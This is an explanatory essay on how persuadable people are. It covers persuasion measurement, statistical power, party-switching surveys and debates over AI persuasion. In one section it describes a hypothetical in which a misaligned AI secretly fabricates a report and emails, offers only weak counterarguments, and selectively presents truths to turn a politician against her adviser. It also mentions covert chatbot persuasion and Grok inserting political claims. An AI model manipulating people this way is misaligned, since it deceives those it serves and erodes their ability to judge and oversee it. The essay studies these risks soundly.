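# How hard are people to persuade? Evidence from party switching, political advertising and human resistance to manipulation

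## What persuasion is and how its effects are measured

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do about politics by communicating with them. Campaigns, governments, newspapers and neighbours all practise it. More recently, so do conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, which reply in ordinary language and can argue a case for as long as the other person stays. Opinions about the power of persuasion have changed a great deal. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence by two economists, traces the modern worry about its power to writers such as Walter Lippmann, who in 1922 saw citizens as nearly helpless before skilled propagandists. By 1960, Joseph Klapper had reviewed the existing research and concluded that mass communication mostly reinforces the opinions an audience already holds.

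People who doubt that AI could manipulate the public tend to side with Klapper. They argue that voters rarely change party, that political advertising moves few votes, and that humans ought to have evolved defences against sources they do not trust. Studies that test these claims seem to contradict each other. In *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, the political scientist Druckman (2022) quotes one good study that found campaigns clearly persuasive and another that found sizeable effects very unlikely. He thought each conclusion was faithful to its own evidence. The studies differed in who spoke, to whom, in what setting, and in what the researchers counted as success.

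### Persuasion, manipulation and influence

Influence is a broader term than persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion by AI language models, uses "influence" for anything that changes a person's beliefs or behaviour, including coercion. It defines persuasion as influence that works through the person's own thinking and leaves room to resist. Druckman uses a definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, which also requires that the effort be deliberate and that it succeed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow do not require success. They define a persuasive communication as any message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing what the receiver does, which excludes payment and force because they are not messages. This definition is more useful for measurement because it allows for persuasion that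 fails.

Manipulation is harder to define. Jones and Bergen treat it as persuasion that works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions, and contrast it with rational persuasion, which openly presents evidence and arguments. They define deception as manipulation by means of false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives examples that seem manipulative but are not covert, such as a teenager nagging for a phone and most guilt trips. Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery that instils a faulty belief or emotion, and others as pressure short of coercion, but each definition misses cases that another covers.

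Experiments on voters usually measure how much people were swayed, but reveal little about how. A persuader who states only true facts, all chosen to favor one side, is a borderline case between honest argument and manipulation, and Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line between them. Most measured effects in this field therefore mix the two, so a small effect does not prove that people recognized manipulation and resisted it.

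### Four things a message might change

A message can change a person's opinion on a policy, such as whether the government should pay everyone a basic income, or her view of a candidate, which surveys usually capture as a favourability rating. It can also change her vote or her party identification, which is the party she says she belongs to or leans towards. Some of these can easily change while others stay the same. A lifelong Democrat may warm to a Republican governor and vote for him once while still calling herself a Democrat. A survey about votes would record that switch, but one about party identification would not.

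Opinions about policies and candidates are attitudes, meaning evaluations of something. Druckman sets out a common model in which a person's attitude is A = Σ vᵢwᵢ, where vᵢ is how good or bad the thing looks on dimension i, wᵢ is how much that dimension matters to the person, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose someone rates a housing development +2 for the economy and −2 for the environment. With equal weights, the attitude is 0. If a message makes the economy matter more to them, changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, the attitude rises to 0.8, although the person has learned nothing new about the development. When party carries nearly all the weight, messages about anything else have little effect on the attitude.

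Behaviour is a further step away, because it also depends on social norms and on whether the person is able to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk with British adults about eight real petitions, then measured both support for the petition and actual signatures. The conversations raised both in two experiments. But how much a version of the conversation shifted opinions barely predicted how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. With so few versions, the true correlation could still be moderate. The more detailed results are stronger evidence that opinions and actions respond differently. Instructing the model to supply information about the issue worked better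 than most strategies at changing opinions but was the least effective at gaining signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

Political scientists call that last effect mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree with a campaign to act. Mobilisation can gain a campaign votes without changing anyone's mind, so evidence about one outcome, such as votes, is a poor substitute for evidence about another, such as opinions.

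### Panels, survey experiments and field experiments

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show which individuals changed their answers, even when changes in opposite directions cancel out in a party's total. Ordinary polls draw a fresh sample each time and can show only that the total rose or fell. But much of the apparent change in a panel's answers to a single question is probably just inconsistent answering. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) report in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* that in their own study of abortion attitudes, answers to a single question correlated at about 0.5 on average between one survey and the next, compared with 0.9 for an index built from several questions.

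A panel cannot show what the same person would have done without the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe two famous panels, published in 1944 and 1954, that followed American voters through presidential campaigns. Few respondents switched party, and those who did had, if anything, seen less of the campaign than the rest. But nobody had assigned the exposure, and people who follow a campaign closely probably hold firmer views to begin with. That alone could produce the pattern, so it doesn't prove that campaigns keep people loyal to their parties. Bias can also make a campaign look more effective than it is. If a campaign concentrates on voters it expects to win, contact and support will go together even if the contact achieves nothing. Statistical adjustment can correct only for the differences that researchers measured.

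Random assignment isolates the effect of a message. If a coin toss decides who gets the message, the groups differ on average in nothing else, and a later gap too big for chance must come from the message. In a survey experiment, recruited participants read the message or hold the conversation inside a questionnaire and usually answer questions straight afterwards. The researcher controls what they see, and the design is cheap. Broockman and colleagues estimated that detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation (a unit explained below) might cost under $500 with paid online participants, and easily over $1 million in the field with the methods then common. However, survey participants are paid to attend to the message, and effects tend to be smaller outside the questionnaire.

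In a field experiment, some people receive the message in the course of ordinary life, by post, at the door or on a screen, and others do not. In the United States, researchers can check turnout against public records, but the ballot is secret, so they generally have to survey people to learn how they voted. Broockman and colleagues put response rates to telephone surveys in rich countries at typically under 10%. Worse, the message may affect who responds. If phone calls for Hillary Clinton make Trump supporters less likely to answer the next survey, the group that was called will look more pro-Clinton even if nobody in it has changed sides.

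A field experiment measures what one more message adds to everything else a voter hears. Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. One advantage, they note, is that opponents do not know who is in the treated group and cannot aim their replies at it, so a result of zero does not mean that two campaigns cancelled each other out. However, these experiments do not show what would happen if a candidate took different positions.

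### Points, standard deviations and closed doors

Percentage points (pp) suit changes in yes-or-no outcomes. For example, a rise in support from 50% to 52% is a rise of 2 pp. For answers on a scale, researchers often divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports its effects in standard deviations (SD), scale points and percentage points (pp). A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's views on basic income moved them 0.36 SD towards its side, or 0.49 points on a five-point answer scale. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a ballot proposal and counted neutral answers as votes against, the effect was 21 pp. For a chatbot that slipped its arguments into other conversations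 over eight weeks, the figures were 0.034 SD, 0.05 points and 1 pp. The same effect in SDs can change many votes or few, depending on how many people are close to switching sides. For example, someone who moves from "strongly oppose" to "oppose" adds to the SD figure but still votes against.

The size of an effect depends on whom researchers average over, as well as on the unit. Suppose canvassers set out to visit 10,000 voters and only 2,000 open the door. Those 2,000 become 5 pp more likely to back the candidate, which yields 100 extra supporters. The average gain across all 10,000 people on the list is 1 pp, which is called the intent-to-treat effect. The complier effect is the 5 pp gain among the people who got the message because they were on the list. Researchers calculate it by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share who opened the door (1 pp ÷ 0.20 = 5 pp), assuming that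 being on the list doesn't affect people who don't open the door. In the eight-week experiment, assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who encountered its argument by 51 pp, so Velez and colleagues converted an intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD into a complier effect of 0.068 SD.

A campaign manager deciding where to spend money needs the intent-to-treat effect. But it is misleading evidence of how stubborn people are, because it also reflects how many of them didn't answer the door.

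### The persuasion rate

One more correction is possible. Some of the people a message reaches would have done what it asks anyway, and nobody can convert them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow compare studies by a persuasion rate that allows for this:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here y is the share of a group that takes the desired action, e is the share that the message reaches, T and C mark the treated and control groups, and y0 is the share who would act without the message. Suppose 51% of the treated group and 50% of the control group vote for a candidate, and the message reaches half of the treated group and none of the control group. Dividing the difference in vote share (0.01) by the difference in reach (0.5) gives a complier effect of 0.02. Half of the voters would have chosen the candidate anyway (y0 = 0.5), so the message could convert only the other half. Dividing 0.02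 by 0.5 gives a persuasion rate of 0.04, or 4%.

The same one-point gap can imply a much higher persuasion rate. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by 1 percentage point but reaches only a tenth of the treated group, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then f = 100 × 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50%. They also calculate a rate of 15.6% for real door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998, which raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2% although canvassers contacted only 27% of households.

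Since y0 is often unobservable, researchers commonly use yC instead, which is safe when the message reached few controls or had a small effect. A deeper problem is that the formula divides an effect among compliers by the unconvinced share of the whole population, which can give absurd answers if the two groups differ. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the true rate as the probability that a person acts with the message, given that the person would not act without it. Suppose a message reaches a tenth of the public and raises action among them from 40% to 70%, while 80% of the whole public would act without it. The formula gives 0.3/0.2, a persuasion rate of 150%, but the true rate among those reached is 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

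Jun and Lee therefore prefer to report a range. If the message dissuades nobody, the rate for the whole population is at least (yT − yC)/(1 − yC), which is 2% in the voting example above. The upper limit is often much higher, because nobody knows how the people the message didn't reach would have reacted. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) distinguishes the average effect, which measures how many people the message moved, from the persuasion rate, which measures how well it worked on people who would not otherwise have done what it urged.

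### How many people it takes to see half a point

An effect of half a percentage point shifts the margin in a two-party race by a full point, but it is hard to detect because two randomly drawn groups will differ a little by chance. When N people are split evenly between treatment and control and about half of them support the candidate, the typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is close to 1/√N. With 10,000 people it is 1 percentage point, twice the size of the effect.

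By convention, researchers count a gap as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A study's statistical power is the chance that it will find such a gap when the effect exists, and the usual target is 80%. A study has that much power when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors, which requires N = (2.8/d)² people, where d is the effect as a proportion. Detecting an effect half as large therefore takes four times as many people. For an effect of half a percentage point (d = 0.005), a study needs roughly 314,000.

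A study needs fewer participants when their earlier answers predict their final ones. If the earlier answers predict a share R² of the variation in the final ones, the required sample is (1 − R²) times the size it would otherwise be. Broockman and colleagues obtained an R² of about 0.25 from a single earlier question and 0.81 from an index of several.

| True effect on everyone assigned | No earlier survey | One earlier question (R² = 0.25) | Index of several (R² = 0.81) |
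|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 3,100 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 1 pp | 78,000 | 59,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.5 pp | 314,000 | 235,000 | 60,000 |

Even in the best column, detecting an effect of half a percentage point takes tens of thousands of completed surveys. If canvassers reach only one in five of the people they try to contact, the sample needed to detect a given effect among compliers, the people who can be reached, is 25 times as large as it would be if they reached everyone.

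Suppose a message adds half a percentage point of support, and a researcher tests it on 10,000 people without surveying them beforehand. The study's power, meaning its chance of detecting the effect, is about 8%. The other 92% of the time, the researcher will report "no significant effect", which a careless reader will take to mean no effect. Power this low is common. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) examined over 16,000 statistical tests from about 2,000 articles and found that the median analysis had about 10% power and only about one test in ten reached 80%.

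The confidence interval around an estimate is more informative than whether the estimate is statistically significant. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, the estimated effect on the ballot question was 1 percentage point, based on 2,566 people, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. That rules out a swing of ten points, but is consistent with both no effect and a gain of three points. Pooling many experiments narrows the interval, so Kalla and Broockman combined the existing field experiments, many of which were too imprecise to be conclusive alone. They also added nine of their own, which newer design methods made unusually precise.

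## Three views of how persuadable people are

Researchers who agree that persuasion has small effects can still disagree about why, and so about whether AI would make the effects larger. One view is that people are hard to persuade, no matter who tries. Another is that persuaders have usually lacked time with each person and that person's trust, and that AI can spend that time and earn that trust. More recently, several political scientists have argued that AI is very persuasive in conversation, but that people seldom have conversations with it in which it could persuade them.

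### The case that people are hard to move

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes published *Risks from AI persuasion* in 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. The essay draws heavily on ideas from another researcher, Carl Shulman, and treats persuasive AI as a danger worth preparing for. But Barnes also gave the sceptics' reasons, which amount to an argument in five steps:

1. Few people change party. Barnes cites a figure of about 5% of Americans moving between Republican and Democratic leanings from 2011 to 2017.
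2. If a short exposure to a message could reliably change political minds, many more people would have changed theirs after some particular broadcast or article.
3. People have tried hard to persuade each other, with little to show for it. Canvassing and other campaign methods seem to have small effects at best. MKUltra, the CIA's secret research programme on mind control, also achieved little.
4. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them, so natural selection should have made people wary as well as cunning.
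5. There should therefore be no easy way for someone you do not trust to change your important actions in a short interaction.

Steps 1 to 3 concern methods that people have already tried, so they cannot rule out an undiscovered trick that a clever machine might find. Step 4 is meant to address that possibility. If gullible people left fewer descendants, few easy tricks should be left to find.

The conclusion covers only short interactions, untrusted sources and important actions, so it does not imply that nobody can be manipulated. A con artist could still deceive a widow after spending a year winning her trust, and a man might still repeat an absurd rumour to show which side he is on. Barnes distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess in order to belong to a group. She thinks the second kind are probably easier to change but matter less.

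She also acknowledged that some of the evidence was weak. She had the impression that MKUltra was not carefully or well run, so its failure proves little. The media studies she looked at found shifts of only a point or two in vote share, but most of them involved very small doses, such as a few minutes of television a week. Her readers disagreed about advertising. One replied that direct-response marketing, which aims for an immediate purchase, demonstrably persuades people on a large scale. Another, who thought advertising effects were tiny, asked three times to see the studies.

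Barnes was writing mostly about individual minds, but writers who think the alarm over AI disinformation is exaggerated also make an argument about audiences. In *Generative AI and elections*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that people mostly look for misinformation that already suits them. The internet holds plenty of it, much of which nobody reads, so making it cheaper to produce should change little. Making it more lifelike should not matter much either, because people judge the source more than the picture, and AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a flawless one from an ordinary account.

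Trust is also slow to earn, and competitors are eager to destroy it. If a newspaper fakes evidence, its rivals can report the fakery. Even a successful lie may not last. Someone who reads on a friend's page that a candidate has withdrawn may believe it for an afternoon, but when no serious outlet reports it, they may stop believing it and trust the friend less.

Some of these sceptics add that fringe propagandists cannot win because governments and large companies will have better AI. That will reassure only people who trust governments and large companies. It is also hard to reconcile with the sceptics' claim that people are hard to persuade, since it assumes that better AI decides who wins a propaganda contest.

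### Is there much room above the best human persuaders?

Another sceptical argument is that the limit lies in persuasion itself, not in the audience. Every skill has a ceiling, beyond which more ability makes no difference. Any bright child can reach it in noughts and crosses, but in chess even the best human players lose to computers. High ceilings tend to occur where the rules are fixed, the results are clear and luck plays little part, and politics has none of these features. A car salesman does well mostly by asking a great many people and finding those who want a car. Famous leaders rarely repeat their success in a different country or decade, which suggests that they owed it to their circumstances. If persuasion is like this, an AI far cleverer than any human might be only a slightly better persuader.

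The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* compares an AI confined to text to a superhuman chess program playing with only half its pieces, which will lose to a mediocre player. Such an AI lacks many of the things that people persuade with, such as money, status, romance and a ride in a nice car. The post ranks persuaders from worse than human, through the salesman and the charismatic leader, up to total control of another person's behaviour. Though sceptical, its author sets the likely limit high, at a persuader as good as the most charismatic leaders in history who could also tailor the message to each listener, and would be surprised by anything beyond that.

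People who expect more from AI point to the same tailoring. A politician has to give one speech to a whole crowd and so stays vague, whereas an AI could spend fifteen minutes with each voter, saying what that voter already half believes. These people also argue that every gifted persuader works on some listeners and not others, so a system that could imitate all of them and pick the right one for each listener would persuade more people than any one of them, even without new techniques.

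*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also disputes the claim that great leaders were merely lucky. It responds to a friend of the author who argued that societies notice new ways of grabbing power and push back. The paper replies that dictators took power anyway. It argues that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening, and that an AI could also wait, or could back many human candidates at once and drop the ones who got nowhere. These examples show that a society's resistance can fail. They are poor evidence that anyone can make it fail on purpose, because people who tried to seize power and never got an opening are mostly forgotten.

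One reader of that post gave an evolutionary reason to expect AI to surpass people at persuasion much later than at mathematics. Persuading others has helped humans reproduce for a very long time, so the human mind is probably well adapted to it, while our ancestors had no need for algebra. The same reader acknowledged that language models already seemed fairly persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that the models have since surpassed human experts, at least in writing. It is therefore possible to be more persuasive than human experts, though this result doesn't show how much more.

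### The case that AI can supply time and trust

Barnes did not think small campaign effects settled how persuadable people are, because existing persuasion, she wrote, is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". She guessed that friends and partners, who have years with a person rather than a canvasser's few minutes, influence people's views much more than campaigns do, though she admitted that good data were hard to find. If AI systems spent as much time with millions of people as friends and partners do, they could have a very large effect with no more than human skill at persuasion.

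She described three kinds of system and gave each a probability:

- **Highly competent persuasion, 15%.** People talk to a charismatic avatar for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie to them and fake its sources. About half of them come away trusting it above other sources of information, at least for the next few days.
- **A companion, 30%.** After some months with an AI persona tailored to them, about half of people have formed an emotional bond with it. It affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls it chooses the opinions.
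- **An assistant, 30%.** The system is so reliable on everyday matters, where people can check its answers, that about half of them trust it over their friends on matters they cannot check. They let it filter their news.

Each figure was her probability that about $100 million of extra effort could produce such a system at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning, not a forecast that AI would sway the public. She thought manipulation would be only one of AI's tools after that point. She called the numbers "very made-up" at the time. They are now of historical interest as a record of how an informed person saw the question before conversational AI was common.

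Barnes's reasoning does not depend on the numbers. She argues that a system can easily practise persuasion, because its developer can ask people what they think after each conversation and train it on their answers. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats. Her answer to sceptics who point out that persuasion fades is that the system only has to persuade people to trust it and to come back before the effect wears off. But she saw a weakness in the training method, because what people say just after a conversation is a poor guide to what they will believe or do months later.

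One of her readers thought the essay focused too much on charming chatbots. The reader argued that even if AI only made censorship a hundred times cheaper and ordinary propaganda twice as effective, ideologies whose supporters had access to it would still spread and harden without chatbots charming anyone.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, develops more fully the idea that AI will earn trust by being useful. Its author thinks people are wrong to picture a salesman, and describes instead a politician whose AI has given her good advice for a long time. She once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often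 away. A think-tank report faults his record, and angry emails arrive from constituents. She does not know that AI produced the report and many of the emails. When she asks for the case in his defence, the AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

On this account, believing the AI is usually sensible, because its advice is usually good and people who stop to check everything fall behind their rivals. The AI may be able to manipulate people without lying, by choosing which true things to mention. The argument assumes only that an AI could convince people of things that are slightly outlandish but believable, not that it could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

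The author expects three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to matter, but the author replies that they are already adopting it. In January 2026, for example, the US defence secretary announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. The second is that people are stubborn when they have reasons not to believe something. The author thinks most incentives will favour believing the AI, whatever the claim. The third is that the truth will come out. The author doubts this because tobacco executives claimed for years that smoking was safe, and an AI that summarises a politician's reading could play down any correction. A rival AI could expose the lie, but only if it had the motive and the opportunity.

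All of this depends on strong assumptions about the AI: that it outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, is trying to deceive them, and faces no special safeguards. One commenter compared such systems to human technical advisers, who also know more than the politicians they serve and often have their own biases, but whom democracies have survived. The commenter added that the post described a temptation to defer to a more competent adviser, and that "persuasion" was the wrong word for this. The author replied that human advisers cannot influence so many decision makers at once, or filter so much of what a politician reads.

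The dispute over the word affects how to read the experiments. If an AI's influence comes from people deferring to it, then testing how well it argues with a stranger for ten minutes will miss most of that influence. The blogger Dynomight, whom the post cites, came to fear AI persuasion for much the same reason. An AI would have a lot of time and trust to work with, and could be entirely honest. People would also find it painful to give up an AI that everyone else was using.

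### Why a good argument is easier to accept than to find

Even someone who trusts nobody may accept an argument that she could not have found for herself. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offers a mathematical account of why finding one is so much harder. In his model, a persuader knows a set of facts F and reports a selection of them, R, hoping to raise the listener's belief in some claim E. The question is whether there is a selection R ⊆ F such that

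π(E | R) ≥ p

where π(E | R) is the probability that the listener gives to the claim after hearing the selection, and p is the level of belief that the persuader wants.

A persuader can check a proposed selection of facts with one calculation of that probability, but finding a persuasive selection can be slow because each fact changes how the others affect belief. Suppose there are nine equally likely possibilities and the claim is true in three of them, so the listener's belief starts at 33%. One fact narrows the possibilities to four, with the claim true in one, which lowers belief to 25%. A second fact, heard alone, does the same with a different group of four. If the two groups share only one possibility, and the claim is true in it, a listener who hears both facts will be certain of the claim. Testing the facts one at a time would not reveal this, and testing every selection could take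 very long because 30 facts allow more than a billion of them.

Wojtowicz's theorem is that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. His published proof mistakenly sets the persuader's target at complete certainty. That makes the problem easy, because each extra fact can only rule out more possibilities, so the persuader can simply report every fact. The theorem is still correct, because a persuader with a lower target has to choose among facts that may rule out both possibilities that favour the claim and possibilities that do not. That choice is at least as hard as the set-cover problem, a standard NP-complete puzzle about covering a collection with as few of the available groups as possible.

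The result helps to explain why people accept other people's arguments even when all the facts are public, and why so many lawyers and advertisers have always been employed to persuade. If AI makes it easier to find arguments, persuasion should become easier too. But the theorem concerns the worst cases, which are hard for computers as well. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, as when someone who wants an average to look high reports only the highest measurements. His model also assumes that the listener trusts the persuader enough to take the reported facts at face value and never wonder what was left out, whereas the sceptics think AI will lack that trust.

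### The case that AI persuades well but seldom gets the chance

Even a persuader with time, trust and excellent arguments must first get people to listen. In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue that almost all research on AI persuasion had tested only acceptance, using paid participants. A campaign must compete for voters' attention, and a chatbot needs more of it than an advert does because the voter must agree to talk.

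Suppose a conversation wins over 5 in every 100 people who have one, while an advert wins over 1 in every 2,000 who see it. The conversation is a hundred times as persuasive, but if the advert reaches all 10,000 voters in a district and only 100 of them agree to a conversation, each method gains five votes.

A company with a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, and could instruct the chatbot to slip political arguments into other conversations. Velez and colleagues think the company would face a dilemma. If the chatbot waits for a suitable opening, it will rarely get one, because few users ever raise any given political topic. If it doesn't wait, users will notice, as they did in May 2025 when Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. They conclude that chatbots are "highly persuasive once a persuasive conversation occurs,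 but such conversations rarely occur ...". They also quote a team that measured large effects in experiments but warned that nobody knew how far people would sustain effortful political discussions with AI outside a survey.

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, combines this position with the older scepticism. He accepts that the most advanced models can change opinions but expects their effect on elections to be limited, partly because attention is scarce and people will discount what a chatbot tells them if they dislike it, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and the media will reduce trust in both.

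Someone could accept the argument about scarce opportunities and still believe that people are very easy to persuade. The argument is reassuring only if people keep using AI as they do now, and habits can change much faster than human nature. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form attachments to them, although keeping people engaged for that long would also be expensive for a campaign. Velez and colleagues similarly suggest that survey experiments might understate the danger, because participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas one in regular use can draw on information about its users and return to a subject for weeks.

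### Where the views part

Four questions divide these positions, and evidence can bear on each of them.

1. **What does party loyalty show?** Sceptics take it as a sign that people resist persuasion. But people might also stay put because nobody they trust has ever made a sustained case for leaving, or because rival campaigns cancel each other out. Nor does loyalty to a party rule out changes of opinion.

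2. **Why are campaign effects small?** If people resist, the effects should stay small even among those who listened. If the contact is too brief and impersonal, longer conversations with more trusted people should achieve more. If most people never receive the message, the complier effect should be much larger than the intent-to-treat effect.

3. **What do evolved defences cover?** Wariness of strangers with obvious motives would protect people from a propagandist, but perhaps not from an assistant they have used every day for a year. A defence that works by checking a source's record could even make matters worse, because an AI that is nearly always right would pass the check and could then mislead people on the rare occasions that mattered.

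4. **Does AI meet the old limits or escape them?** It has already escaped the shortage of time, since one system can talk to millions of people at once. Whether it can win enough trust, and whether people will choose to discuss politics with it, are harder to tell. Experiments with strangers inside a questionnaire cannot settle either point, however large the effects they find.

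## How often voters change party and what that shows

The 5% figure that Barnes used matches one from the Voter Study Group's *Party Hoppers* (2017), in which Robert Griffin compared what the same Americans said about their party in December 2011 and July 2017. He counted independents who leaned towards a party as its supporters. By 2017, 13% of supporters had left their party, with 8% becoming independents and 5% joining the other party. The 5% figure therefore leaves out most of the people who left.

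### Party identification in the United States

Three other panel surveys found more party switching in less time. Pew Research Center's *Partisan Identification Is ‘Sticky,’ but About 10% Switched Parties* (2017) drew on five surveys of the same people over the 15 months around the 2016 election. Pew repeated the study with 11,077 registered voters between 2018 and 2020, a period that included a pandemic, mass protests and an impeachment. The sociologists Sean Bock and Landon Schnabel, writing for Good Authority, used the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey that questioned some of the same people in 2016 and 2020. They found markedly more switching than the survey had shown between 2008 and 2012.

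| Source | Period | Crossed to the other party | Became independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter Study Group | December 2011 to July 2017 | 5% | 8% |
| Pew Research Center | December 2015 to March 2017 | 11% of Republicans, 10% of Democrats | no separate figure |
| Pew Research Center | September 2018 to July 2020 | 9% of each party | no separate figure |
| Good Authority | 2016 to 2020 | about 10% | about 15% |

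Pew found twice as much crossing between parties in 15 months as Griffin found in five and a half years, most likely because the surveys treated people in the middle differently. Griffin's respondents could be counted as "independent" or "not sure", whereas Pew's breakdown places nearly everyone with one of the two parties. A wavering Republican might count as an independent in Griffin's survey and as a Democrat in Pew's. The surveys may also have kept different kinds of people. Pew warned that counting only people who answered every survey could overstate party loyalty, since they tend to be more interested in politics, so it used a statistical model to fill in the missing answers. Griffin's last survey reached 5,000 of the 8,000 people questioned seven months earlier. If the people who dropped out were the least interested in politics, his figure would be too low.

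Official records give a much lower figure. In 31 states and Washington, DC, voters can register with a party, and D'Elia-Kueper and Ghitza's *Voter Registration and Party Switching* tracked those registrations in a national database. Between the 2020 election and mid-2022, 2.6% of registered Democrats and 2.6% of registered Republicans left their party, and fewer than 1% of either group joined the rival party. Between 2016 and 2018, 3.8% of Democrats and 3.3% of Republicans left. These figures don't depend on voters' memories, but they are roughly a minimum, because people don't have to update their registration when they change their minds and, according to the paper, usually do so after they have already begun voting differently.

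### Gross and net change

Party totals hide most switching between parties. Suppose 1,000 people vote in two elections, and each of two parties gets 500 votes in the first. If 10% of each party's voters switch to the other party in the second, 100 people have changed party, but each party still gets 500 votes.

| | Voted A the second time | Voted B the second time | Total, first election |
|---|---|---|---|
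| **Voted A the first time** | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| **Voted B the first time** | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| **Total, second election** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The gross change is 100 people, or 10% of the voters. Two ordinary polls would show only the net change, which is zero.

Cohen, Krause and Abou-Chadi, in *Comparative vote switching*, call the two quantities volume and balance. If pᵢⱼ is the percentage of the electorate that moved from party i to party j, the volume of movement between the two is pᵢⱼ + pⱼᵢ, and party i's balance is pⱼᵢ − pᵢⱼ. In the table, the volume is 5 + 5 = 10 and the balance is 5 − 5 = 0. Something similar happened in Denmark in 2019, when the Social Democrats moved to the right, lost voters to other left-wing parties, and gained about as many from the right.

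A small imbalance in switching can decide an election. If parties A and B start with 500 voters each and 10% of each side switch, the changes cancel out. If 12% of A's voters switch and only 8% of B's do, the total number of switchers is still 100, but A loses by 480 votes to 520. That 4-point margin is larger than Donald Trump's 1.5-point margin in the 2024 popular vote.

In Pew's 2018–2020 panel, party switching changed the makeup of each party but hardly changed its size. Of all registered voters, 4% went from Republican to Democrat and 5% went the other way. Among white voters without a college degree, 12% of Democrats became Republicans and 6% of Republicans became Democrats. Among white college graduates, 4% of Democrats became Republicans and 8% of Republicans became Democrats.

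### How much of the switching is real?

Random mistakes in survey answers tend to cancel out in an average, but they inflate a count of switchers, because one wrong answer can make a loyal person look like a switcher. Suppose nobody in a panel ever changes party, but a random 3% of people give the wrong answer in each survey. The chance that someone answers wrongly in exactly one of two surveys, and so appears to have switched, is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 6%, which is more than Griffin's entire 5%.

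Pew's 2017 figures could have arisen even if nobody changed their mind, which shows how hard it is to tell error from change. Besides the 10% or 11% who ended up in the other party, 9% left at some point and came back. If four-fifths of partisans always gave the same answer and the remaining fifth picked a party at random every time, the results would be similar. Over five surveys, half of that fifth, or 10% of the total, would end up in the opposite party from the one they started in, and just under 9% would leave and return.

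Other answers these people gave Pew make it unlikely that they chose a party at random. In April 2017, 84% of the Republicans who had switched parties disapproved of Trump's performance as president, while 84% of those who had stayed approved of it. If the switchers had chosen at random, their opinions would not have fitted their new party so well. Pew surveyed only 129 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points, but even 69% disapproval would be far from an even split. A good part of the switching was probably real, though the raw figure of 10% is probably too high.

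Political scientists have long tried to remove this kind of error. Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler did so for many panels in *Partisan Hearts and Minds* (2002), and concluded that party identification is considerably more stable than people's raw answers suggest. If anything, this makes the sceptics' first premise stronger than it appears from the surveys.

### Votes in American elections, from 1968 to 2026

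Americans have also become less likely to vote for different parties in successive presidential elections, which is a smaller step than joining the other party. Corwin Smidt, a political scientist at Michigan State University, studied these "floating voters". MinnPost's *Electorate's portion of 'swing voters' reaches a new low* reported his findings in 2015: about 15% of regular voters switched between 1964 and 1968, but only about 5% did in the most recent elections he studied.

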